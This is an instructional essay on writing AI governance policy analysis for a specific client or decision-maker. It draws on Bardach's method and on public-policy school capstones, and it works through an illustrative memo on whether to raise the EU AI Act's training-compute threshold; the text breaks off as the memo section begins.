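# Writing AI governance analysis for a specific client or decision-maker

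## What it means to write policy analysis for a client

Policy analysis means comparing what a government or other organisation could do about a problem and advising on the choice. Schools of public policy usually teach it as work for a client, a particular person or organisation that has a problem and will use the analysis to deal with it. Much of the writing on AI governance has no such client. Its writers publish it on internet forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum, or as think-tank reports, for anyone interested to read.

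Both kinds of writing can start from the same topic but address different questions. Suppose the topic is which AI models a safety law should cover. Lawmakers often draw the line by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, because a developer can work it out before release and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. A forum post on the subject might be titled "Are compute thresholds a good way to regulate frontier AI?" Its author would ask whether compute tracks danger, how a developer might get around a threshold and what could replace it, and might reasonably conclude that thresholds are a rough proxy worth keeping for now.

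Now suppose that an official in a state technology department has to send the governor's office wording for a bill by the end of the month. The official has to choose between a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, one of 10²⁶, and one based on the developer's revenue, knowing that the department will have six people to enforce it. The finding that compute is an imperfect proxy matters to the official only if it favours one of these three wordings. The official needs to know how many companies each version would cover now and in two years, what compliance would cost them, what six people could check, and which version could get through the legislature. The forum post would help with some of that, but the official would have to work out the rest alone and in a hurry.

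The *client* is the person or body that the analyst works for and whose approval the analyst most needs. The *decision-maker* is the person or body with the authority to adopt the recommendation. In the example, the analyst's client is the official, but only the legislature and the governor can turn the wording into law, so the memo also has to make sense to people the analyst may never meet. Sometimes one person is both client and decision-maker, as when a minister asks her own staff which of two regulations to sign. The *audience* is everyone who ends up reading the analysis, including opponents. *General-audience writing* is analysis that an author publishes for whoever reads it, with no particular decision-maker in mind.

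### Bardach's eight steps and his idea of a client

The definition of a client as the person whose approval counts most comes from Eugene Bardach, a political scientist who began teaching policy analysis workshops at Berkeley in 1973 and has coached some 400 student projects there. His textbook grew out of a handout for students who had skipped lectures. Bardach, in the fourth edition of *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (2012), divides the work into eight steps, which he calls the Eightfold Path:

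1. **Define the problem**: state what is wrong, often as too much or too little of something.
2. **Assemble some evidence**: collect facts that bear on the problem and on what the options would do.
3. **Construct the alternatives**: draw up the courses of action that someone could take.
4. **Select the criteria**: choose the standards for judging the results, such as cost or risk reduced.
5. **Project the outcomes**: estimate how each alternative would turn out on each criterion.
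6. **Confront the trade-offs**: work out how much of one good result each choice gives up for another.
7. **Decide**: pick an alternative as if the decision were the analyst's own.
8. **Tell the story**: explain the problem, the options and the conclusion to the client and other readers.

Analysts rarely go through these steps once and in order. Bardach expects them to double back and change the problem definition and the list of options as they learn more. The seventh edition of *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (Bardach and Patashnik, 2023) keeps the same eight steps, though step seven now has the longer name "Stop, Focus, Narrow, Deepen, Decide!" It also has an appendix of tips for working with clients, which the fourth edition lacks.

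Bardach discusses the client most directly in his eighth step, when the analyst has to think about who will read the result. He puts the client first among those readers and suggests that the client will often be a superior in the analyst's own organisation, or whoever is paying for the work. He wants the analyst to consider whether they have a long relationship and whether they meet face to face, because that determines how easily the analyst can clear up a misunderstanding later. A memo to a boss in the same office can therefore leave out things that a report to a distant funder has to include.

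A client can also settle parts of the analysis before it begins. Bardach's example is a client who tells the analyst to find an extra million dollars for a programme in next year's budget. That client has already defined the problem and narrowed the criteria, so the analyst has little choice in those steps and works mainly on the others. Similarly, if the governor's office had already promised a compute threshold, the useful question would be where to set it, since the decision to have one would already have been made.

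Bardach's other requirements are looser than a reader might expect. He writes that the recipients of an analysis may be "broad and diffuse audiences" as well as paying clients or employers. He also doesn't require a recommendation. Whether the analyst states one depends on what the client expects, and an analyst may instead set out the trade-offs and leave the choice to the reader. The seventh step is mainly a private test of whether the analyst can settle on a course of action. An analyst who can't probably hasn't finished the analysis, and will have trouble convincing anyone else. The model analysis in the book's appendix is a study of mandatory minimum sentences for drug dealers by RAND, a research organisation whose reports many people would class as think-tank work. By Bardach's standard, a LessWrong post that compared three versions of a threshold and laid out the trade-offs could also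 count as policy analysis, even if no client was waiting for it.

### Harvard's Policy Analysis Exercise

The professional schools are stricter. At Harvard Kennedy School, students in the Master in Public Policy finish the degree with a Policy Analysis Exercise (PAE), a report of about 40 pages or 10,000 words for a client organisation. The most detailed rules are in *IGA-150Y* (Bunn and Marks, 2024), the syllabus for a 2024–25 seminar that guides students of international and global affairs through the PAE. It allows governments, international organisations and non-profits as clients, and for-profit firms only in rare cases and with approval. The topic must directly address a problem the client is "currently grappling" with. The school also tells prospective clients that every project must concern an actual policy decision or problem, and that library research alone isn't enough. Even a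 good general survey of the arguments about compute thresholds would not qualify.

The work takes most of an academic year. In 2024–25, students named a topic, client and preferred faculty advisor by 17 September. A month later they sent a research plan to the client and their professors. An ethics form followed in October, and students could not interview anyone until the seminar leaders had approved it. A progress report was due in November, a first draft on 18 February and the final version on 8 April. The school's current guidance for clients gives a slightly shorter period, from September to the end of March. Bunn and Marks strongly encourage students to write with a partner or in a small group. They also devote the last class of the autumn to making and selling recommendations. Here again the decision-maker may not be the client, so students have to work out who would need to act for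 their advice to take effect, and what that person's incentives and priorities are.

The client gets the analysis free, apart from expenses such as travel, and in return is supposed to talk with the student regularly, comment on drafts and provide information. But Harvard Kennedy School doesn't let clients require approval of the final product or its conclusions, or let students accept payment for the project itself. The student keeps the copyright.

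Grading follows the same logic. The faculty advisor and the seminar leader assess the finished report, which counts for 80% of the grade. The remaining 20% is for what Bunn and Marks call "citizenship", which includes meeting deadlines, helping classmates, behaving professionally and the client's feedback. Taken literally, Bardach's definition would make the professors the client, because the student most needs their approval. But the arrangement makes sense, because a student whose grade depended on pleasing the client would have a motive to tell the client what it wanted to hear.

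At the April 2026 showcase, Harvard Kennedy School (2026) featured Naveen Krishnan's study of how mobile phone operators can defend themselves against Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks now that AI has made attacks faster. Krishnan did not name the client, a research lab that advises the private sector. The study asked how much of their defence operators should automate and how quickly they need to share intelligence. Krishnan also published related work in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about national security, so the project served the general public as well as the client.

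A project from the year before had a better-known client, the French developer Mistral AI. In "Adaptive Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", Lucas Schmuck looked for ways to let rules change as the technology does. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2025), Schmuck advised the company to argue for adaptive rules over static ones, to choose one or two of the regulatory tools in the report and think through how they would work, and to press for regulators with more capacity. Two of the three recommendations are about what to advocate, because Mistral can lobby for a regulation but can't enact one. Maximilian Bauer, whose project appears in the same year's list, had a client much closer to the decision. Bauer identified and ranked possible uses of AI in Massachusetts's unemployment assistance department, and Harvard Kennedy School names the state's labour secretary as the client.

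### Princeton's policy workshops

Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA) has run its version, a policy workshop for graduate students, for nearly three decades. Each class writes one report together. According to Princeton SPIA's *Workshops & Task Forces*, eight to ten students analyse a policy problem "usually for real-world clients". A workshop may therefore have no client, whereas Harvard's rules require one for the PAE. The recommendations are supposed to be creative but also realistic about institutions and politics.

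Princeton SPIA's *Highlighting Policy Workshops and Experiential Learning at SPIA* (2021) describes how a workshop usually runs over a single autumn semester. Students spend the first half of the semester studying the issue, most do fieldwork and interviews over the autumn break, and by the end of the semester they have written a final report and presented it to the client. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Policy Workshop Tackles Climate Finance Challenges in Dakar* describes a workshop in Senegal that followed this plan closely. The students prepare for six weeks, partly by meeting officials and academics online, then spend a week in the country and pull the findings together for a partner organisation when they return.

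Learning to write with many other people is part of the training. Princeton SPIA's *Policy Workshops Offer SPIA Students Real-World Experience in Public Affairs* (2025) describes a class on conservation and local government in Kenya, whose members argue over how to position their report just after returning from a site visit. Eduardo Bhatia, who taught the class, remarked that none of them had ever written a paper "with eight other people". Few official papers have one author, so this is much closer to how government departments write than to how people write for forums.

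Other schools have similar courses. Columbia SIPA's *Capstone Workshops* put teams of about six students to work on "a live consulting project" for an outside client. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in State and Local Governments* (Baumgartner, Klein and colleagues, 2026) was written at the University of Wisconsin for the Beeck Center, a research centre at Georgetown University. It advises governments to check whether they are ready before adopting AI, to settle early who owns a project and to treat data security as a top priority. The Beeck Center's role is to pass this advice on to the people in state and local government who would have to act on it, and they are nearly as scattered as the readers of a think-tank report.

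### Forum posts and think-tank reports

Most people who write about AI governance in public have never had an assignment like these. LessWrong grew out of a community interested in reasoning well and now carries a lot of writing on AI safety. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have. Posts on either site reach researchers, employees of AI companies, grantmakers, students and people with unrelated jobs who follow the subject closely. Some officials also read these sites, but an author can't count on reaching them.

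A typical forum post is an essay of any length, published under the author's own name or a pseudonym. Many open with a short summary and an "epistemic status", a line or two on how confident the author is and why. Authors often leave their doubts and abandoned ideas in the argument. Readers vote on the post and reply underneath, sometimes at greater length than the post itself, and authors correct mistakes that commenters find. Bardach's warning against "compulsive qualifying" is sound advice for analysts writing for a busy client, but on a forum the qualifications help readers find weak points in the argument.

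Think-tank reports are more formal and aimed more at government. Think tanks hope to reach legislative staff, ministers' advisers, journalists and company policy teams, and often promote a report with an event or a newspaper article. A report usually has an executive summary, some background, the analysis and a set of recommendations, which it may address to "Congress", "governments" or "AI developers". These are decision-makers of a sort, but "governments" covers many people with different powers and deadlines, and perhaps none of them asked for the report.

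Writing this way helps build a shared understanding of a subject. An official can ask whether a threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ only because other people have already worked out what a compute threshold is and what it might be for. Making an analysis public also lets specialists the author has never heard of find its flaws, whereas only members of Harvard can read the full text of a PAE in the university's library.

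Public writing can also set an agenda, by raising a problem before any official has a decision to make about it. GovAI, a research institute that specialises in AI governance, started this way. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that about ten years ago the founders acted on the then-speculative premise that AI would transform the world, when the most impressive systems were "more or less toys". An analyst at that time would have had trouble finding a client with a pressing decision about advanced AI.

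GovAI now says its mission is to help decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI. Garfinkel says those people lack information about the present situation, a full picture of their options, and a sense of the trade-offs, a list that could almost come from Bardach. Companies drafting safety policies and government bodies drafting public policy increasingly ask the institute for advice, which is client work or close to it. But much of its output is public. Some of that work has an obvious decision-maker whether or not it has a client, such as research on how the US Department of Labor could carry out its instructions to measure AI's effects on jobs. GovAI's researchers have also forecast how many frontier models will exceed various compute thresholds through 2028, and published the forecasts for anyone to use. The official with a bill to draft by the end of the month would want those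 numbers first, but would still have to choose between the three wordings.

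## Choosing the client and agreeing on the question

The official in the threshold example had a deadline, a list of options and a known number of staff. Most analysts start with less, often just a topic they care about, and have to work out who could use an analysis of it.

### Who has the power to act

It makes sense to start with the client's authority, because an official who can't act on the advice can only pass it on. *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide posted on the EA Forum, separates formal powers, such as regulating companies or funding research, from informal ones, such as setting the agenda. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, can stop American companies from selling advanced technology abroad, a formal power that matters a great deal for AI. White House offices can't make laws, but they can steer the agencies that carry them out.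 The guide's test for any institution is whether it controls money or rules directly, or can reliably influence those that do.

An analyst should be able to say which office can take which action, under what law, budget or internal policy, and by what date. In the threshold example, where the department proposes wording and the legislature passes the bill, the analyst needs to find both the department's deadline and the last day a legislator can introduce a bill this session.

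The analyst also needs to know what stage the decision has reached. A decision in central government typically goes through eight stages, and one in a state government would go through much the same ones.

| Stage | What happens | In the threshold example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Someone notices an issue | Researchers point out that state law ignores the most capable AI models |
| 2. Publicity | Campaigners, researchers and companies draw attention to it | Think tanks publish reports and hold round tables |
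| 3. Monitoring | Officials follow it and discuss whether to raise it | The technology department asks someone to keep track |
| 4. Escalation | Officials write to senior leaders | The department sends the governor's office a note |
| 5. Steer | Leaders tell officials to ignore it, watch it or bring options | The governor's office asks for wording by the end of the month |
| 6. Advice | Officials set out options and recommend one | The official compares the three wordings |
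| 7. Decision | A leader chooses | The governor backs one of them |
| 8. Implementation | Officials draft the law, make a business case or start a consultation | Lawyers finish the bill and the department plans enforcement |

One complaint about AI safety work is that most of it stops after the first two stages. This is based on impression rather than a count, and GovAI's advice to companies and governments that ask for it is an exception. But the complaint fits the many think-tank reports whose recommendations are addressed to "governments" in general.

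At the advice stage, an analyst could give the official a few pages to send on with little rewriting. These pages would state the decision and its date, answer the official's questions about coverage, cost and enforcement for each wording, and recommend one wording. At the implementation stage, something closer to a legal or administrative draft is useful. The analyst might write the clause itself, including a definition of training compute that settles whether later fine-tuning counts, along with the form developers would fill in and a first-year work plan for the six staff.

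One reason to go straight to these later stages is that an idea can lose its meaning or its priority each time one person hands it to another. An understaffed department may also welcome a finished draft. But someone must already have done the earlier work, because a governor who has never heard of training compute is unlikely to read a clause that defines it.

### Whether anyone wants the advice

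An office can have all the authority it needs and still not want to hear from an analyst. Akash (2024) writes in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* that when nobody checks for interest, a researcher often picks an appealing topic, spends months on a paper of 20 to 50 pages, and then finds that it doesn't bear on anything that anyone has to do. This is one supervisor's experience, based on talking with about six research fellows at ERA, an AI fellowship in Cambridge.

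Akash tells researchers to name the specific people they want a piece to influence, and to favour projects where they have some way of getting it to those people. They should also talk to a few likely readers before starting. Akash usually writes an outline of one or two pages and shares it with about ten people who can criticise it or make introductions, telling them what kind of feedback would help.

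Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replied that researchers should talk to their audience even more than this. Wildeford recommended doing so at the beginning to learn the audience's constraints, in the middle to refine ideas, and at the end to get someone to act on the work. Wildeford said that spending half of a project's time on talking is "not crazy". That would take ten working days of a four-week project, but an analyst would probably learn only from a conversation that the department will have six people for enforcement, and that number could rule out an option.

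The Harvard seminar has a good list of things to find out in these conversations. Once students have identified the decision-maker's incentives and priorities, Bunn and Marks ask them whether the recommendation would help with those priorities, hinder them or not affect them. If the governor's main concern is persuading technology companies to build data centres in the state, a revenue threshold that catches every large investor would need a much stronger defence than its merits as a safety measure. Bunn and Marks also want students to work out, before they design the research, what kind of evidence would change the client's mind.

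An official who crosses out an option in the outline, sends an internal document or asks whether the analysis could be ready by the 20th probably intends to use it. One who only replies that the outline looks interesting may just be being polite, which is easy to mistake for demand.

Sometimes nobody in government currently wants the work. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests three responses. Analysts can try to raise interest with better arguments. They can take the level of interest as fixed and look for proposals that reduce AI risks while also serving something officials already want, such as preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Whittlestone insists that this second benefit be genuine. An official who found it was a pretext would have good reason not to trust the analyst again. Or analysts can draft policies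 now and keep them ready for when interest rises. That period can be short. *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Turning a topic into a question

Once there is a client, the analyst has to find out how much of the question is still open. Bunn and Marks have students ask which steps of the analysis the client has already completed, and with what results. A client who has already defined the problem may still leave much of the analysis open. In Bardach's example, a client asks for a way to protect a subway system from terrorist attack. The analyst can't choose a different problem, but still has to come up with the alternatives, work out what each would achieve and compare them.

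More often the client's statement of the problem is vague. It usually comes from the political debate around the client, the language of which Bardach calls "issue rhetoric". This language tends to name something people dislike and hint at a cause. Bardach treats it as raw material that the analyst should turn into a problem someone could measure and the available institutions could address.

Suppose the governor's chief of staff had begun by telling the technology department, "We need to get a handle on dangerous AI." No office could answer that. The analyst might first ask what prompted the request, and learn that legislators had asked the governor which companies were training the most powerful models and how those companies tested them, and that nobody in the state government knew the answers.

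Bardach warns against putting a solution into the definition of a problem. His example is "There is too little shelter for homeless families", which makes it harder to think of ways to keep families from losing their homes than "Too many families are homeless" does. Here, "The state has no compute threshold" would make the same mistake. A better definition would be "The state learns too little, and too late, about how developers test their most capable models."

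Bardach would then want to know how many such developers there are and how many of them currently tell the state anything. He would also want the analyst to check any causal claim in the definition. If the department received every test result but had nobody who could interpret them, the shortage of information wouldn't be the main problem.

After adding the limits on staff and time, the analyst might ask, "Which developers should the bill require to report their safety tests to the technology department, given that six people will enforce it and the governor's office needs wording by the 31st?" The department can answer this question. The two compute thresholds and the revenue threshold are now three possible answers, and the analyst can add a fourth if they find a better one.

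### When to contest the client's framing

Clients can be wrong about their own problem. Bardach describes a group of Berkeley students whose client was the Oakland Police Department. The students began by thinking that the city had too many halfway houses for people with mental illness, but concluded that the main problem was that some were badly run. Bardach recalls that they struggled to get away from the client's assumptions. The two definitions lead to different policies, because closing well-run houses would not fix the badly run ones.

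An analyst has good grounds to object when the framing depends on a factual claim that the evidence contradicts, or when it excludes an option that would do better by the client's own standards. For example, if the higher compute threshold and the revenue threshold turned out to cover the same five companies, the analyst should tell the official that the choice between them hardly matters and that the bill's reporting duties deserve the attention instead. But when the client has made a choice about values, such as an elected governor putting investment ahead of a small reduction in risk, the analyst can explain its drawbacks but should leave the decision to the client.

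Bardach expects analysts who work in an office to negotiate the problem definition with their colleagues and superiors. This is easiest at the outline stage, before anyone has put much into the answer. It helps to write the question in one sentence and ask the client to confirm it in writing. If later conversations change the question, the analyst can send a new sentence.

### Who controls the findings

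The analyst and client also need to agree on who may publish the work, who may edit it, and what happens if the client dislikes the conclusions. Part of the answer depends on what the analyst thinks a client is owed. David Weimer and Aidan Vining, in their textbook *Policy Analysis*, describe three roles:

- An **objective technician** owes the client an honest prediction of what each option would do. Technicians keep some distance from the client's political fortunes and leave judgements about values to the client.
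- A **client's advocate** owes the client loyalty in return for access and influence. Where the evidence is ambiguous, advocates of this kind read it in the client's favour.
- An **issue advocate** puts a cause first and treats the client as a way to advance it. Issue advocates may change clients if another would serve the cause better.

Suppose the governor prefers the revenue threshold, but the evidence slightly favours a compute threshold. The technician would report that and stop. The client's advocate would tell the official in private, then help to make the best honest case for revenue. An issue advocate who fears a catastrophe from AI might argue for the strictest wording and, if that failed, take the analysis to a legislator who agrees. None of these roles permits the analyst to misstate the evidence. Many people come to AI governance because they worry about a particular risk, which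 inclines them towards issue advocacy. A client should know whether an analyst has this inclination before sharing anything confidential.

AI companies have recently had to negotiate similar terms with outside evaluators, who test models and safety practices rather than advise on policy, but who may also reach conclusions that displease the organisation supplying their evidence. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

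The terms Anthropic announced in October give METR more freedom. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

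In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the unusually specific terms for one of them, the safety lab Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of the work essential to the pilot.

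The terms of access should be as precise as the terms of publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. A policy analyst whose client offers "whatever you need" should reply with a list of the documents and people they need access to.

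Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each partnership has to work out its own. A policy analyst can borrow the better clauses. For example, the technology department might have ten days to remove confidential facts from the analysis but no right to change the conclusions, and the analyst might be free to publish once the bill is public and to mention that the department removed something. Some government clients will refuse because they want advice to stay private. An analyst can reasonably accept that, but should do so before starting work.

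### Working without a commission

An analyst can write for a particular official without being asked. The best candidates are officials in bodies whose pending decisions are already public, such as an agency that has opened a consultation, a committee with a hearing date, or a department that a new law requires to write a rule by a certain day. These bodies' published documents usually show which options they are considering and which they have ruled out. A consultation also gives the analyst a way to deliver the work, since the agency has asked for submissions and set a deadline.

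These documents rarely contain everything a client would have mentioned in the first meeting. Someone who has held the same or a similar post can supply some of what is missing. The analyst should show that person the draft and ask which parts they would have skipped, who else would have had to approve the recommendation and what would have blocked it. A former official's knowledge goes out of date, particularly after an election, so the analyst should state any important assumptions in the draft. If it assumes a staff of six and the department now has three, the reader can then see which conclusions to change.

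Some clients are a bad choice, even if they asked for the work. If the analyst can't name a power that the client would use to act on the advice, the client is probably only an interested reader. "Policymakers" and "the international community" fail this test. A client with no deadline can keep putting off reading the analysis, and one the analyst can't reach may never see it. It is also a bad sign if the client has already decided and can't think of any finding that would change the decision, because the analyst would then be writing a justification. Often one of the client's colleagues would be a better choice. For example, a legislator who admires the analysis but sits on the wrong committee may have a colleague on the right one, with a hearing in three weeks.

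## From the options to a written recommendation

The state bill in the earlier example was invented, but the European Union has a similar decision to make, and there is enough published evidence to analyze it. Suppose the client is a head of unit in the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. They must advise whether the Commission should change the Act's training-compute threshold. The law and the model counts below are real, but the client's request and the advice are illustrative, and some numbers are assumptions, marked as such.

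### The decision

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

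Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission writes and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the article as requiring the Commission to update the threshold when necessary.

The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ in December 2026, despite long pressure to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026,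 and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

The analyst compares three options: keep the threshold at 10²⁵, raise it to 10²⁶, or raise it to 10²⁶ and designate dangerous smaller models case by case. The Commission can designate models whatever the threshold is, so the analyst assumes that it would use this power only under the third option.

### Criteria and the outcomes matrix

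The client's resources suggest one criterion. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Bardach advises writing criteria as instructions rather than questions, so this analysis uses four instructions: cover the dangerous models, keep the caseload within what 36 people can check, limit compliance costs, and let providers know in advance whether the rules apply to them.

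The analyst also needs a base case to compare the options with. This should be the number of models that an unchanged threshold of 10²⁵ would cover in later years, which won't stay at today's level. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so more developers can afford a training run of any given size.

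Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch estimates that only two of them are above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. GovAI's forecast from the same year gives 90% ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ for the end of 2028. There doesn't seem to be a newer count for 10²⁵, so the analyst assumes 70 in early 2027, which is roughly what steady growth from 33 towards the middle of GovAI's range would give. Subtracting the 30 or so projected above 10²⁶ leaves about 40 models between the two thresholds.

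No public data show how many of those 40 models are dangerous. The analyst assumes that five are, and that case-by-case designation would catch four of them. The analyst also assumes that compliance costs €2 million per model per year, that screening a model takes one person one week, and that designating one takes half a staff-year.

| Option | Dangerous smaller models covered (assumed) | Models to oversee, early 2027 | Models to oversee, end of 2028 | Compliance cost in 2027 (assumed) | Can providers tell in advance? |
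|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10²⁵ | 5 of 5 | 70 | 103–306 | €140m | Yes |
| Raise to 10²⁶ | 0 of 5 | 30 | 45–148 | €60m | Yes |
| Raise to 10²⁶ and designate | 4 of 5 | 34, plus about 3 staff-years of screening and designation | 45–148, plus designated models | €68m | Not always, below 10²⁶ |

These counts overstate the work somewhat, because they include models not offered in Europe and because a company can use one safety process for several models. But this applies to all three rows, so it does little to change their order.

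No option is best on every criterion. Bardach would rather have the analyst state the trade-off in outcomes than score each cell out of five and add up the scores, which he warns are often arbitrary. Compared with keeping 10²⁵, raising and designating would free 36 models from the rules and save €72 million a year, but it would miss one dangerous model.

### A break-even calculation

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a model is to cause serious harm, which nobody knows. Break-even analysis replaces this with an easier question. In Bardach's example, a car safety standard costs $50 million a year and saves 25 lives, or $2 million per life. An official only has to decide whether a life is worth at least $2 million, not exactly how much it is worth.

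For AI models, let *C* be the yearly cost of covering one more model, *H* the size of the harm in euros, and Δ*p* the amount by which coverage reduces the yearly probability of that harm. Covering the model is worthwhile if

Δ*p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm is a cyberattack costing €10 billion and *C* is €2 million, coverage has to reduce the attack's annual probability by at least 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. That seems plausible for a model that can break into networks by itself. It seems much less plausible for a chatbot about as capable as models people have been downloading for two years, because an attacker could use one of those instead.

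The same formula can compare two whole options. Keeping the 10²⁵ threshold costs €72 million a year more than raising it and designating models. To break even, the wider coverage would have to reduce the yearly probability of a €10 billion attack by 0.72 percentage points, or about 1 in 140. Most of that reduction would have to come from covering the one dangerous model that designation missed. On these assumptions, the extra coverage looks too expensive.

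### The recommendation and what would reverse it

The analyst should recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and designating smaller models case by case. Only raising the threshold would save another €8 million a year but leave all four designated models outside the rules. Keeping 10²⁵ would formally cover them, but by the end of 2028 the unit could have as many as eight models per person and might not look closely at the dangerous ones.

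The assumption that five of the 40 models are dangerous matters most. If screening found 20, designating them all would take ten staff-years, more than a quarter of the unit, and it would be simpler to keep the automatic presumption. This could well happen, because better training methods make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today more capable than GPT-4 was with twice as much. That is also a reason to keep the threshold low even as cheaper hardware pushes more models over it. Epoch AI also found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Models like this should be among the first the unit screens if their compute is below the new threshold.

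A larger estimate of the harm could also reverse the advice. If the worst case were a €1 trillion catastrophe, keeping the 10²⁵ threshold would be worthwhile even if it reduced the yearly probability by only about 1 in 14,000. A client who thinks models of this size could cause such a catastrophe should keep the lower threshold and ask for more staff. Halving the assumed compliance cost probably wouldn't change the choice, because it would only move the break-even point from 1 in 140 to 1 in 280.

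### Making it concrete

"Raise the threshold and designate dangerous smaller models" is still too vague to adopt. Jason Green-Lowe, who was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, uses four questions to make a proposal specific. For the higher threshold, existing law answers most of them:

1. **Who must act?** Any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, if the model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train or the Commission has designated it.
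2. **What must they do?** Notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Green-Lowe wants active verbs here, because a law can require a company to test or publish something but can't usefully require it to "be safe".
3. **Who judges whether they have done it?** The AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
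4. **What follows if they haven't?** The Commission can restrict the model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explained.

The same questions are harder to answer for case-by-case designation because the analyst hasn't yet specified who will find the dangerous models. The analyst might propose that four people in the evaluation unit screen every known model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP within three months of its release, and send the European Commission a draft decision for each model that meets published criteria. Those criteria could start with a model's autonomy and use of tools, since the Commission has already said that either can be decisive.

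Drafting the legal text can expose mistakes that are easy to miss in a general argument. When the Center for AI Policy wrote model legislation for a US regulator of advanced AI, people kept asking which department would run it. The staff studied the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They also heard from employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within Commerce, that NIST had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. NIST isn't a regulator, though it could look like a natural home for the work. The group concluded that Commerce would need a new office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. A literature review would probably have missed NIST's reluctance, because academics rarely write about the agency's preferences.

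Drafting the EU measure would reveal a similar problem. The delegated act can change the number, but the Commission must decide each designation separately, so the head of unit can't promise that designations will be quick. The analyst should find out how long a designation would take before recommending a policy that relies on them.

### Writing the memo

A *decision memo* gives a decision-maker the options, their consequences and usually a recommendation, in a few pages. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Policy Analysis Exercise*, a writing guide for students, advises putting the recommendation first, even if the client won't like it, and using tone to handle any awkwardness. It describes the package as a pyramid, with a summary at the top, the memo below it and the appendices at the base. Senior people read the top, and their staff check the rest. Each part should make sense by itself, since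 many readers will see only one.

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tested a similar format in a competition it launched in February 2026. It gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios, including autonomous weapons and effects on the workforce, and a four-page template like those officials use to advise political leaders. Entrants had to set out the main options and recommend what a particular leader should do, writing for an official with 15 minutes to read the brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The centre received 29 submissions, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market. The organisers said they would help the best entrants reach decision-makers, but they haven't reported that anyone acted on a brief, so the competition shows that people can write in this format but not whether the format works.

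The first page for the head of unit would contain the recommendation, the date by which the client must act, and the assumption that five of the 40 models are dangerous. The matrix and a paragraph on each option would come next. The break-even calculation needs only two sentences in the memo, with the working in an appendix.

The memo should then answer the objections that the client will hear from others:

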